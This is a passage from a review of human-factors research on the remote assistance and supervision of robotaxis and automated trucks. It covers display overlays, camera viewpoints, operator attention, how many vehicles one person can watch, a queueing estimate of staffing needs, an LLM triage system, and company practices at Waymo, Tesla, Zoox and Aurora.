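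Brandt and colleagues tested whether the overlays would make people complacent, or less inclined to check the system. The overall comparison suggested some difference between the groups, and complacency scores were highest in the group that saw coloured objects, but no two groups differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers also note that the system worked perfectly, so there were no errors for complacent participants to overlook.

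An experiment with real street video found some benefit. Srinivasan, Tribulowski and Lindner (2024), in *Evaluation of Different HMIs to Improve Operator Hazard Perception and User Experience*, seated 37 people at a remote-driving desk with three large screens and showed them 15 half-minute clips. Nine clips contained a hazard, such as a woman pushing a pram into the road without looking, somebody stepping out between parked cars, or a toy car that suggested a child might be near. Participants pressed the brake when they would have braked in traffic, then said what the hazard was.

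People named the hazard correctly more often when it had a box around it, and rated the task as easier, at 2.2 instead of 2.7 on a scale where 7 is very difficult. Correct answers increased mainly for toys, prams and other objects that hinted at a child out of sight. But the boxes drew attention to these objects without explaining why they mattered. Six participants found the boxes misleading, and seven did not think an unattended pram or parked bicycles were a hazard at all.

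This experiment overstates how useful boxes would be on the road, because the researchers chose where to put them. A box around the one important object in a clip partly gives away the answer. Detection software would also box every parked car and every person waiting at a bus stop.

A poor connection can hide road users much as fog does. Schrank, Wendorff and Oehl (2024), in *Assisting the Remote Assistant*, showed 117 people online clips of real city traffic at different video resolutions, with and without an overlay of lidar points coloured by type to make pedestrians and vehicles stand out. The overlay's effect on what people perceived depended on the resolution, and according to the group's 2026 paper it improved awareness when visibility was low. The researchers measured awareness objectively instead of relying on self-ratings, which makes this some of the better evidence for overlays.

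### Looking at the vehicle from above

A view from above can show how close the rear wheel is to a kerb, which the front camera cannot. Researchers disagree about whether the view from above helps overall.

*Bird's Eye View Effect on Situational Awareness in Remote Driving* (Boker and Lanir, 2023) compared an ordinary front view with two layouts that added a bird's-eye view. The extra view did not improve participants' situation awareness, and in some cases it made important features of the surroundings harder to perceive. Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki, who later tested a similar display on a real vehicle, report in a table of earlier work that the participants were 150 people recruited online who did not drive anything. Boker and Lanir returned to the question in *Don't Let the Pigeon Drive the Bus!* (2026).

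An extra view might do harm for at least two reasons. Objects look unfamiliar from above, and Schrank and colleagues, citing Boker and Lanir, list poor object recognition among the drawbacks of the overhead view. Looking at the overhead view also takes the operator's eyes off the street itself.

Raising the camera only a little seems to work better. Musicant, Botzer and Richmond-Hacham (2024), in *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload in Simulated Teledriving of a Vehicle*, had 148 students drive a simulated car along a kilometre of city street twice, once with a camera at a driver's eye level, 1.4 metres above the road, and once with a camera on the roof at 2 metres, tilted slightly downwards. The roof camera showed less of the horizon, more of the kerbs, and part of the car.

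The students finished in an average of 213 seconds with the roof camera and 246 without it. They also reported less frustration and mental demand with it, though by less than half a point on a nine-point scale. There were 20 collisions with the roof camera and 19 without it. Musicant and colleagues conclude that the higher camera improves efficiency without compromising safety. The efficiency gain is well supported, but the collision figures are compatible with anything from a 43% lower risk with the roof camera to about twice the risk. The only practice drive used the roof camera, which may have given it a small advantage. Musicant and colleagues also mention that people tend to underestimate their speed from a higher viewpoint, so some of the time saved may have come from students driving faster than they realized.

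Higher viewpoints suit some manoeuvres and not others. In *Effects of Viewpoint Presentation Methods on Driving Workload in Vehicle Teleoperation Systems*, Fukuzawa, Kaede and Watanuki (2026) had 11 young men drive in a simulator with views from the cockpit, from behind and above the car, and from straight overhead. The men rated both elevated views as more usable than the cockpit view for parking and for tight S-shaped and right-angled bends, but less usable in back alleys and on slopes. Hills look flat from straight above, and participants found it hard to control their speed when they could not tell how steep the road was. The ratings did not differ significantly on motorways or mountain roads.

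The same experiment tested each view in a virtual-reality headset, which might restore some of the missing depth. The headset reduced the reported workload for several driving skills, but five of the 11 participants felt ill and had to stop. The remaining participants are too few to justify recommending the headset, which a remote operator would have to tolerate for a whole shift.

### What the high cameras showed at the junction

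In the German junction experiment, participants using a camera 3.2 metres up at the front of the bus could see oncoming vehicles 116 metres away in clear weather. With a camera looking straight down from 30 metres, they could see them only within 69.5 metres, because the edge of the picture cut off the rest of the road. At 40 km/h, this cut the warning time from 10.4 seconds to 6.3. The overhead camera was better for pedestrians walking in the same direction as the bus, because it showed them while they were still about 16 metres behind. The front camera showed them only once they were nearly eight metres ahead.

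The choice of camera mattered little in clear weather and with boxes, but a lot in fog without boxes. In that condition, the front view led to 0.36 collisions per turn and the two elevated views to 0.65 and 0.23. With boxes, all three views led to 0.12.

It is unclear which elevated view did so badly. In the results, it is called the "third-person" view, which the paper describes as coming from above and behind the bus. But the paper's list of camera positions gives that name to the camera 30 metres up, looking straight down, and the discussion section warns designers about the *bird's-eye* view because of its lower performance. A camera 30 metres above the road could well struggle in fog with 25 metres of visibility, so the two labels may be swapped in the results. The small advantage in decision time reported for the bird's-eye view, 23.8 seconds compared with 26.9 for the third-person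 view, is uncertain for the same reason.

Robotaxis have no camera 30 metres up, so Schrank and colleagues suggest that such a view could come from roadside cameras or from a 3D scene built from sensor data. In their simulator, the view was an ordinary rendered picture in which every object was correct and complete.

### Driving a real vehicle with camera and lidar

Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026), in *Revisiting Direct Control*, tested a view from above on a real vehicle. Eighteen people, mostly students, drove a car-sized electric platform around an obstacle course in a car park, 40 metres long and 10 metres wide. They had to park between cones, make a tight turn, get through a chicane and stop at a line. Each drove the course three times:

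- **Camera:** a front view with smaller pictures from two side cameras.
- **Lidar:** a cloud of laser points seen from a virtual camera seven metres above the vehicle, with colours to show distance.
- **Combined:** the front camera picture alongside a lidar view from straight above.

All three displays also showed the path that the vehicle would take at the current steering angle.

| Average result | Camera | Lidar | Combined |
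|---|---|---|---|
| Usability (SUS, 0 to 100) | 64.7 | 51.1 | 77.9 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 42.7 | 48.0 | 34.6 |
| Time for the course | 149 s | 168 s | 144 s |
| Collisions | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Distance from the stop line | 45 cm | 28 cm | 27 cm |

People clearly preferred the combined view, and its usability score was significantly higher than both of the others. Its advantages in workload and time were significant only against lidar alone. Collisions did not differ significantly between any of the displays. People hit slightly more obstacles with the combined view than with the cameras, so the results don't support Kuczma and colleagues' conclusion that the combined view "maximizes safety margins".

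People stopped about 17 centimetres closer to the line with both displays that included lidar, which makes sense because a view from above shows where the front of the vehicle is. The difference was not statistically significant, but with 18 people only a large difference would have been. The researchers also removed about 7% of the data as outliers to keep extreme manoeuvres from distorting the averages, although those manoeuvres are some of the most important data in a study of safety.

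The camera display was at a disadvantage because the cameras were only 60 centimetres above the ground. The researchers had positioned the sensors to suit the vehicle's automated driving and did not move them for the experiment. It is hard to judge the distance to a cone from that height, so a plan of the surroundings helps more than it would if the cameras were on the roof. The lidar displays were also limited, because software removed points below a height of 20 centimetres to keep the picture simple. On a street, that could remove a low kerb.

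The connection was also much better than a robotaxi's would be. The operators sat in the same car park as the vehicle, and the video transmitter added no more than 25 milliseconds of delay, though nobody measured the total. The vehicle averaged less than walking pace, so a longer delay might not have done much harm on this course, although it would matter in traffic.

The vehicle drew the lidar display on board and sent it to the operator as video instead of sending the lidar points, which could be a useful approach for fleets. It avoids the two-second delays that Fezeu and colleagues measured when they sent lidar clouds over 5G, and the compressed video need not use much more data than another camera feed. However, the operator would have to accept a fixed viewpoint or wait for the vehicle to redraw the scene.

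### Coloured regions in place of detail

Another way to save data is to simplify the picture. In semantic segmentation, software colours every pixel according to what it belongs to, perhaps with one colour for road, another for vehicles and a third for people. A picture with few colours and large plain areas compresses well.

In *How different levels of semantic segmentation affect human perception of driving scenes*, Cohen, Borowsky and Lanir (2025) tested hazard perception and situation awareness in two user studies. They varied how much of the scene the software coloured and which types of object it picked out. When it coloured only selected types, people generally did as well as with a realistic view, and sometimes better.

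The result suggests that drivers can do without much of the texture in a street scene. This is encouraging for systems such as SEG-JPEG, although it is not a direct test of SEG-JPEG's grey, heavily compressed pictures. A remote assistant may need more of the texture than a driver does, because interpreting a gesture takes more detail than noticing a pedestrian.

### Why the results disagree

Kuczma and colleagues present their experiment as a challenge to Boker and Lanir. They argue that people who drive a vehicle have different needs from people who only watch, and that earlier studies therefore underrated the view from above. They are probably partly right, because a driver who has to stop at a line uses that view constantly, while a spectator has little reason to look at it.

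The two results contradict each other less than they seem to. Boker and Lanir measured awareness and found no gain. Kuczma and colleagues measured how well people drove and how much they liked the display, and the clear advantage over the cameras was in the latter. Watching instead of driving can't fully explain the difference, because the participants at the German junction did not drive and the boxes helped them enormously.

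A better explanation is that an added view or overlay helps when it supplies something the task requires and the camera picture lacks. In fog, the boxes showed cars that nobody could see. In the car park, the lidar plan showed the gap between wheel and cone, which a camera at knee height shows badly. In the scenes used by Brandt and by Boker and Lanir, the front camera probably already showed most of what people needed, and the additions gave them more to look at. This would also explain why the lidar overlay helped when the video was poor. However, this interpretation was made after the results were known, and no experiment has tested it by varying both the task and the missing information.

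Participants' prior experience may also matter. Nearly everyone in these studies had years of experience looking through a windscreen and almost none looking down on a car. A few minutes of training is unlikely to make up for that, and professional operators might do better with a view from above after a month of using one. Schrank and colleagues recommend testing this with trained staff.

For choosing a display, the evidence supports roughly the following:

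| Task | View with the best support | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Parking and tight turns at very low speed | Front video with a view from above | Kuczma and colleagues, Fukuzawa and colleagues; mostly ratings |
| Ordinary city driving | Front video from the roof | Musicant and colleagues; faster, with no clear effect on collisions |
| Narrow alleys and slopes | Front video from the cockpit | Fukuzawa and colleagues; 11 people |
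| Choosing a gap in fog | Video with boxes | Schrank and colleagues; only with correct boxes |
| Understanding a clear scene | Plain video, with little gain from additions | Brandt and colleagues, Boker and Lanir |

None of the experiments compared rebuilt scenes with video on the questions remote assistants find hardest, such as what a hand signal means or which lane a confusing set of cones closes, and none found that a rebuilt scene can safely replace video for a remote assistant. The closest test of replacement was driving by lidar alone, which got the worst ratings and the slowest times.

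### The missing test: scenes with mistakes in them

These studies treat the overlay or rebuilt scene as a source of information about the road. For oversight, it matters more whether people notice when the overlay or scene is wrong, but nobody in these experiments had the job of catching the software's mistakes.

An operator has to look at a pedestrian to notice that she has no box, so the clear warning described in the previous section can be missed. Schrank and colleagues say boxes help because they make road users stand out, so that people are more likely to attend to them. If that is right, boxes may also draw attention away from anybody who doesn't have one. An operator who would search the whole street on plain video might check nine boxed pedestrians and miss a tenth without a box. Boxes could therefore reduce collisions in every experiment so far and still make people worse at catching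 a common-cause error. Nobody knows whether they do, because the experiments used correct boxes.

A test would be fairly easy to design. Participants would answer requests from stopped cars using plain video, video with boxes around detected objects, or a rebuilt scene alone. In some requests, the software would have missed a pedestrian, detected an obstacle that wasn't there, mislabelled a vehicle or used an outdated map. The researchers would count how often people approved dangerous plans and how often they rejected safe ones. Both counts are needed because someone who refused every request would never approve a dangerous plan but would leave every car stranded.

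The main difficulty in testing whether people catch the software's errors is that errors are rare. The 37 people at the German junction made 888 decisions between them. If the software missed somebody in one case out of 100, only about nine of those decisions would have tested whether the human noticed. With errors in one case out of ten, there would be 89. Divided between two displays, that is just about enough to tell a catch rate of 80% from one of 60%. But participants who see a mistake in every tenth scene will soon start looking for them, so the measured catch rates would be too high for both displays. A fleet operator could get a more realistic answer by occasionally inserting a false scene into its staff's ordinary work, with the car safely parked and the approval button disconnected.

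## Experiments on attention, judgement and watching several vehicles

Even with a sharp, complete and up-to-date picture, a remote operator needs time to work out what it shows, and other vehicles may need attention in the meantime.

### How long it takes to understand a scene

In the psychology doctoral thesis *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, Mutzenich (2022) examined how long a remote operator needs to build situation awareness and whether extra information helps. One experiment added a rear-view picture, road sound or both to the front-camera video. Participants' awareness was worse with the rear view than without it.

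In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) had expected the opposite, that a second view would improve awareness by making the scene more immersive. In that study, ten people watched eight clips filmed from a car in southern England. When each clip stopped, they said aloud what was happening and what would happen next. The rear view was in the top left corner of the picture, at about 35% of its size. If the thesis used a similar layout, the inset may have covered something useful, or people may have spent time looking at traffic that didn't matter. An operator about to approve a lane change does need to see behind the car, so it would make sense to show the rear view for those decisions and hide it for others.

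The spoken descriptions also raise a problem with measuring awareness, because people moved back and forth between explaining the scene and predicting what would come next, instead of going through Endsley's three levels in order. Fixed questions can also miss things a person knows. For example, someone who noticed the rain cannot show it if no question covers the weather.

The best evidence on actual times comes from a laboratory in Karlsruhe, Germany. In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml showed 18 people six real street scenes filmed on a rainy day, each with a request for help from the car. In one version of the task, participants only had to label the obstacle with one of three buttons, "free", "static object" or "dynamic object". They took 28 seconds on average from accepting the request to submitting the answer. Pressing a button takes a second or two,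 so most of that time probably went into watching the video and deciding. Participants saw each scene three times and got faster over time, so a first look at an unfamiliar street may take longer than the average.

A delay of half a minute is acceptable when a car has stopped but too long in an emergency. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 report in which the robotics researcher Missy Cummings and others called it unsafe to make a remote operator take over a fast-moving vehicle within seconds. Remote takeover would then be limited to vehicles that are moving at less than about 16 km/h or have already pulled over.

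### Three, five, seven or nine cars

Estimates of how many automated vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from two to 12. Bogg and Birrell, at Coventry University in England, thought the estimates varied because most experiments mixed watching vehicles with helping them. For *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), they had 24 people watch vehicles without helping them.

Participants watched videos from three, five, seven or nine simulated cars on a large screen, for 15 minutes at each fleet size. They had to spot any car that was stuck or had stopped driving itself, and pass it to an imaginary colleague. The cars often stopped for ordinary reasons, such as a red light, for about 20 seconds on average. Roughly once every ten minutes, each car also made a longer stop, averaging 51 seconds, that the researchers designed to tempt participants to intervene.

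Situation awareness was best with five cars, and monitoring with five to seven. People could cope with nine for a while without doing significantly worse. With only three, they started to micromanage and called for help when the car didn't need any. In Coventry University's statement on the study, Birrell said five vehicles keep the operation efficient without overwhelming the operator.

Five cars is a reasonable number for this task, but the cars in the experiment often needed attention. With nine cars, a long stop occurred about every 67 seconds. Watching a fleet whose cars rarely get stuck would be less demanding but might also be boring, and no participant watched for longer than 15 minutes at a time.

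### An alert that made people intervene less

*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) reports another result from the same experiment. Each video had a coloured border, a timer showing how long the car had been stationary, and a short text message from the car. The border normally turned amber after the car had been stationary for ten seconds. In the final event for one car in each trial, the researchers left the border unchanged, expecting people to overlook stuck cars without the alert. Instead, people intervened more often, both when the car needed help and when it didn't.

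Bogg and Birrell explain this psychologically. A stationary car is an unfinished task, which makes people tense, and most people would rather act than wait. The amber border calmed them because it made the car seem aware of its situation.

The instructions to participants suggest a simpler explanation. They defined amber as "stopped, but probably only temporarily" and green as "not stopped", so a border that stayed green while the car stood still was wrong, and participants had good reason to suspect a fault. The designers had intended amber as a warning, but their definition made it sound reassuring.

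On either explanation, the amber border reduced not only needless calls for help but also the calls that the researchers wanted people to make. The text messages had an even stronger influence. Participants helped 92% of the time when the car asked for help, and left it alone 94% of the time when it didn't. Most of the cars that didn't ask were fine, so the 94% doesn't measure blind trust, but it is still discouraging for anyone who hopes that a human watcher will catch a car that is in trouble and hasn't detected the problem.

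People also lost patience, becoming more likely to intervene the longer a car stood still (correlation 0.83). More than half of the needless interventions involved cars that were picking up or dropping off passengers, where the watcher could not tell whether anybody was getting in. Some participants suggested a camera inside the car, which seems a cheap way to prevent many of these mistakes.

### Watching a fleet and dealing with its problems

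Unlike the watchers in Coventry, who could hand every problem to somebody else, the operators in *Exploring Remote Operation of Heavy Vehicles* (Andersson, Rizgary and colleagues, 2023) had to watch for problems and resolve them. Fifteen employees of the Swedish truck maker Scania each looked after ten simulated trucks running between two depots, keeping them evenly spaced and responding when something went wrong. In one event, a bathtub blocked the road and a truck sent a request to cross the side line to get round it. In another, a truck's sensors could not confirm that a puddle was safe, so the operator had to drive the truck through it remotely.

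Several participants missed alarms, and some were bored even though the session lasted only an hour and a half. Several thought ten trucks were manageable if nothing else was going on, but participants worried about trouble with several at once. Switching between watching, advising and driving bothered them less than the researchers had expected, and they found the problems themselves harder.

These are impressions, mostly from professional developers of automated or remotely operated vehicles, so they don't show that ten is a safe number. The missed alarms are more informative. Participants wanted the system to rank alarms by importance so they would know when to drop one task for another.

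Kalamkar, Biener and colleagues (2023), in *Remote Monitoring and Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested what happens when someone drives one vehicle while watching others. At universities in Coburg and Bamberg, Germany, they copied a control station that the car-parts supplier Valeo uses for four vehicles. Sixteen people watched for a traffic jam on a vehicle's route, a nearly empty battery or a frozen camera picture, and called out a keyword when they saw one. Each 15-minute session had 18 alerts that participants had to report and 18 that they had to ignore. In half the sessions, they also drove a simulated car along a set course.

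Participants missed 25% of the relevant alerts when they were only watching and 51.7% when they were also driving. Kalamkar and colleagues advise against giving one person both tasks at once, and the difference is large enough to justify that advice.

Driving seems to have made people miss some alerts entirely. When they did notice one, they responded in 3.5 seconds, compared with 3.3 before, which was not a significant difference. The paper's results do not support the claim in its introduction that reaction times were a quarter longer. One participant reported looking for alerts only at red lights.

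The exact percentages depend on the design, because each alert disappeared after five seconds. In a real control room, an alert can stay on the screen until somebody deals with it. But missing one alert in four is poor for people with nothing else to do. In a second experiment, a tidier screen layout made people about a tenth faster but did not significantly reduce the number of alerts they missed.

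In the first experiment, participants missed 42.2% of the alerts when they saw copies of the monitors inside a virtual-reality headset, compared with 34.5% on the real monitors. In Mutzenich's thesis, however, people who watched 360-degree driving videos made faster and more accurate decisions with a headset than with a screen. The two results are compatible because a headset makes it easier to look around a street, but a bank of flat monitors gains nothing from being virtual, and participants complained of blur at the edges. With a newer headset, reaction times were equivalent to those with a real screen.

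### Choosing, tapping or drawing a path

After understanding the scene, the operator must give the car instructions that its software can use. Colley and colleagues compared three ways of doing this in their simulator, ROADS. Twenty-three people, with an average age of 24, guided cars through motorway-style roadworks seen from above. They chose one of the car's suggested paths, clicked a series of waypoints or drew the path with the mouse. The car handled its own speed and collision avoidance. One to four cars requested help at once, and participants had two minutes to get them all through a 600-metre stretch.

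Nick and colleagues in Karlsruhe compared waypoints and drawn paths with the three buttons for labelling the obstacle, a simple form of perception modification. Participants handled one request at a time and used a pen on a touch screen.

| Way of answering | Usability in ROADS (SUS, 0 to 100) | Workload in ROADS (up to 20) | Time per answer in Karlsruhe | Workload in Karlsruhe (1 to 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
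| Choosing a suggested path | 82.5 | 6.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Labelling the obstacle | not tested | not tested | 28 s | 5.0 |
| Setting waypoints | 65.2 | 8.0 | 36 s | 6.2 |
| Drawing the path | 58.5 | 9.7 | 34 s | 6.9 |

In ROADS, participants did best on every measure when they chose a suggested path. They missed the fewest requests, left cars waiting for the shortest time and kept them closest to the middle of the lane. Their performance when drawing paths got much worse as the number of requests grew, and with four cars they missed far more requests than with the other methods. Part of the reason is that drawing one car's path without zooming out took at least ten separate strokes, compared with seven inputs for waypoints and three for suggested paths.

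Two of the paper's claims about satisfaction also contradict its own figures. Lower scores are better on its scale, so suggested paths, at −1.20, scored best of the three methods, and one request (−0.86) scored better than two at once (0.47). The paper instead reports lower satisfaction with suggested paths and the highest satisfaction with two simultaneous requests. Its figures therefore don't support the idea that two requests at once is the ideal number. Average workload rose from 5.5 with one request to 7.8 with two and 9.5 with four.

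In the Karlsruhe study, the three methods did not differ significantly in time. Labelling was significantly less work than the other two, and people liked waypoints least. They rated drawing as more usable than waypoints, the reverse of the result in ROADS. This is probably because the tasks differed: drawing a short detour around one obstacle with a pen is much easier than drawing 600 metres of road with a mouse while three other cars wait.

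In *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (2024), Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer compared a steering wheel, a mouse and keyboard, and a touch screen. Participants preferred to enter the path and the speed separately, with the mouse and keyboard or touch screen, although this took longer than using the wheel.

These experiments provide little evidence about wrong answers, which matter more for oversight than slow ones. Nick and colleagues recorded time, workload, opinions and eye movements, but not whether the answers were right. In ROADS, the car always suggested at least one path that worked. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that suggestions could be poor in practice, and recommend waypoints as a fallback when none is good.

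A fallback helps only if the operator notices that the suggestions are bad. Someone who has approved 50 good suggestions in a row may not look closely at the next one, and the quickest method also makes it easiest to approve a plan without checking it. Drawing a path at least forces the operator to look at the road. The experiments so far have measured convenience, so it would be worth testing whether people who draw or tap a path catch more hazards than people who pick one from a list.

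### How many cars one operator can serve

The answer times make it possible to estimate how many staff a fleet needs. Suppose that:

- a fleet has 40 cars on the road;
- each car requests help once an hour, at a random time;
- every answer takes 30 seconds, close to the times in Karlsruhe;
- one operator answers the requests in turn and does nothing else.

The operator receives 40 requests an hour, or one every 90 seconds on average. At 30 seconds each, answering them takes 1,200 seconds, a third of the hour. About one request in three has to wait because the operator is busy with another car.

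The average wait in such a queue is *u* / (2 × (1 − *u*)) × 30 seconds, where *u* is the share of time that the operator is busy. With 40 cars, *u* is 0.33 and the average wait is 7.5 seconds. With 90 cars, *u* is 0.75 and the wait is 45 seconds. With 110 cars, the wait is almost three minutes, even though the operator is still free for five minutes in every hour. Fleet managers therefore can't plan to keep operators busy all the time, because random bunching of requests alone would leave cars stranded.

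Suppose next that the request rate rises tenfold, for example because a power cut darkens a city's traffic lights, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025. The 40 cars would then send 400 requests an hour, which would take 12,000 seconds to answer. That is 3.3 times the operator's available time, so the queue would grow.

The queue eventually stops growing because a car that is already waiting sends no new request. Each car now drives for about six minutes between requests, and the operator can answer 120 requests an hour. The fleet settles at about 12 cars driving and 28 standing still, each of which waits roughly 14 minutes for its turn and may be blocking the junction it couldn't handle. More than 20 cars are already standing after ten minutes.

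Four operators could handle the surge, and each would be busy 83% of the time. On a normal day, the same four would each be busy only 8% of the time, and no company will want to pay for that much idle time. Sharing staff between cities is a better solution. If ten such fleets pool ten operators and one fleet has a tenfold surge, the total work would occupy 6.3 people full time, so the pool can cope. But pooling fails if every fleet has trouble at once, for example because of a faulty software update.

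The estimate of 30 seconds per answer may be too low for a crisis, because unusual scenes take longer to understand and an operator may also have to send a crew or talk to a passenger. At 60 seconds per answer, the operator would be busy two-thirds of the time even on a normal day.

An eight-hour shift at the normal rate would contain 320 requests. Participants dealt with 30 in ROADS and 18 in Karlsruhe, so neither experiment tested how well people judge a scene after hours of similar ones.

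### Doubts about large fleets

In their research review *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (2026), Bogg, Birrell and colleagues question commercial proposals for one person to supervise more than 30 vehicles. They think these proposals are too optimistic in assuming that a remote operator can easily replace a safety driver in the car. They point to delay, divided attention, poorer awareness and heavier workload, and conclude that some remote roles should be limited or avoided.

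Thirty vehicles is far more than the five to seven that people watched best in Coventry, but fewer than the 40 in the staffing example. The numbers differ because the jobs differ. None of these experiments showed that a person can continuously watch 30 vehicles, but one person can probably answer occasional requests from that many on an ordinary day. A company that quotes a number this large has therefore given up continuous watching, even if it calls the job supervision.

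This means the software must detect problems and request help. Returning to continuous watching would not easily solve this. Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, warns that long inactivity makes people complacent and slow to react when the computer driver misbehaves.

Military drones raised similar problems earlier. Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, did some of the first research on improving the remote supervision of drones. In Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026), she says that communication delays or a stressed remote operator could put lives at risk. Axios adds that managing robots remotely can be a problem, especially in a crisis. The staffing example is consistent with this, since a crisis brings more requests and makes each one harder.

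According to the drone news site DroneLife, a working group under a NASA contract found in 2025 that communication requirements affected workload and performance more than the number of drones did. For robotaxis, this would suggest counting requests, phone calls and messages per hour instead of cars per operator. A fleet of 20 cars in a city full of roadworks could need more staff than 60 cars in a quiet suburb.

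### Sorting requests by urgency

If operators can't get to every car, software could direct them to the ones that matter most. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FleetAgent*, describe such a system from Purdue University and a Toyota laboratory. It works roughly as follows:

1. Each car sends a compact message with nearby map lines, the objects it has detected, their predicted movements and the path it plans to take. This takes about 40 kilobytes, compared with 25 megabytes for uncompressed pictures from all its cameras.
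2. Software on a central server picks out the objects and map lines that matter most to the planned path.
3. A large language model describes the scene, explains the car's plan and judges whether it is a good one.
4. It also gives the plan an urgency score from 0 to 10. Zero means safe and efficient, 5 means safe but inefficient, and 10 means immediate danger.

The operator would see the highest scores first, with a short explanation to help them switch from one car to another. FleetAgent took 4.4 seconds on average to assess a scene, which is too slow to prevent a crash but much faster than a person. One graphics processor assessing 40 cars one at a time would need almost three minutes for a full round, although processing several at once could save time.

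This could fill a gap in request-based oversight. The program checks the car's plan even if the car hasn't requested help, so it might catch a mistake the car is about to make with high confidence.

Sorting requests by urgency can make a surge less dangerous, though it doesn't give the operator more time. If one in ten of the 400 requests in the staffing example is urgent, the 40 urgent ones take 20 minutes of the operator's hour. If the scores identify them correctly, the operator can answer them promptly while the routine ones wait even longer than before.

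Peng and colleagues tested this on recorded drives. In some, they replaced the human driver's path with a worse one, such as one that accelerated towards the car in front. They counted a score as a failure if it was lower than the human-checked rating, or more than two points higher. FleetAgent failed on 12.1% of the plans, compared with 13.6% for the best result from GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI.

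That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because 1,693 of the 1,982 plans in the test set came from human drivers and most of those were probably safe. If all 1,693 were rated 0, a program that gave every plan a 0 would fail on at most the other 289, or 15%, while missing every dangerous plan. A 9 that should have been a 10 also counts the same in the failure rate as a 0 that should have been a 10, though only the second error would leave somebody in danger at the back of the queue.

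FleetAgent also depends on what the car has detected, so it is open to the same common-cause error as a scene drawn from the object list. It can also steer the operator's attention to another car, because a plan to drive through an undetected pedestrian gets a low score. The test used recorded drives with annotated objects, so it did not include missed detections.

A fleet could reduce the risk by sending a few camera pictures with each message and having separate software look for road users missing from the object list. It could also show operators a random sample of low-scoring cars, which would reveal how often the scores are wrong. Peng and colleagues have so far tested FleetAgent only offline and without human operators, and plan to study whether it improves operators' decisions.

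## What operators and companies report about working fleets

Few of the experiments used professional remote operators, and none took place in a robotaxi company's control room. Information about what happens there comes mainly from company statements, along with accounts from a few outside observers and some working operators. The companies choose what to publish and have a commercial interest in making their cars look autonomous, and outsiders cannot check most of their numbers.

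### Waymo's 70 agents

In February 2026 Waymo reported having about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any given time for its 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. The cars were driving over four million miles and providing over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so the fleet drives about 340 miles for every hour of agent work.

The figure of 43 cars per agent includes cars that are parked or charging. If the cars average 15 mph on the road, about 1,600 are moving at a typical moment, or 23 per agent. The system sends each request to an available agent certified for that type of task, rather than assigning each agent particular cars.

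These ratios don't show how often people help. Suppose an answer takes 30 seconds, as it did in the Karlsruhe experiment. If agents spend half their time answering, each gives 60 answers an hour, and the fleet gets one answer for every 6 miles it drives. If they spend a twentieth of their time answering, the fleet gets one for every 57 miles. The same 70 people could staff the fleet in either case, and Waymo does not disclose how busy they are. Some also do other work, because the 70 include the Event Response Team, which deals with collisions, police officers, passengers and tow trucks.

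Companies also need enough remote staff to handle peaks in requests. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, requests overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff, according to the company's explanation, reported in Thubron's *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*.

Waymo's fleet has grown since February. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, reports roughly 4,000 cars in October and more than half a million paid rides a week, but doesn't give the number of agents. With 70 agents, there would be about 57 cars per agent. At February's ratio, the planned 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty.

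### What Waymo's agents may do

The simplest requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether a car is empty or clean. For harder requests, agents can use the live cameras, the rewind function and the 3D picture described earlier. Waymo says agents can influence the car's path in three ways: marking a lane as closed, asking the car to use a particular lane, or proposing a path for it to consider.

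In one of Waymo's examples, a truck needs to get through a narrow, blocked street, and a remote agent guides the Waymo car onto a private driveway, where it would not normally drive, to make room. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, similarly says its remote agents suggest or approve choices that may take the vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour.

In such cases the agent grants an exception to the car's usual rules. The ADS can check whether the driveway is clear, but it is less obvious how it could check whether the exception was a good idea. The agent's judgement therefore matters more than is suggested by the phrase "additional context", which several companies use.

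Waymo maintains that it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent in the US can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles. At that speed, the car moves about 27 centimetres during a 300 ms signal round trip. Up to February, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

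### How far other companies go

Tesla goes further and lets remote staff take direct control of a car as a last resort, according to its letter to Senator Markey. They can do so only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla wrote that direct control can begin only when the car is stationary. Before handing over control, the software checks the connection and the car's condition. Without taking direct control, staff can nudge the car forwards or backwards, change its route or restart its systems.

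At ten miles an hour, a car travels about 4.5 metres a second. If the total delay were half a second, as in the Luxembourg car park, and the operator took a second to react, the car would travel 6.7 metres before starting to slow down. That is tolerable for moving a stranded car out of a junction, provided nobody steps in front of it. According to the report by Cummings and others cited earlier, remote takeover might be acceptable below 16 km/h, which is about the same limit.

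By Tesla's account, its staff work from a queue of requests and do not connect to cars at will, so they don't watch the fleet. However, Futurism relays a January 2026 news report that Tesla appeared to be supervising some of its robotaxis more closely, with people following them in other cars, while Elon Musk, its chief executive, was saying that the robotaxis drove with no safety monitor on board.

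Zoox lets its remote staff suggest a path but not drive. According to its letter, the company tracks how busy these staff are in real time, and if they are too busy it brings in more people, moves work to another centre or takes robotaxis out of service. Taking cars out of service would help in the previous section's staffing example, where ten minutes of trouble left 20 cars standing, but only if Zoox acted before the queue formed, because a car that is already stuck still needs help.

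Aurora's trucks are the least able to wait for a slow answer, because a truck stopped in a motorway lane is dangerous. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody replies, for example by pulling off the motorway on their own.

### Baidu, WeRide and the meaning of a ratio

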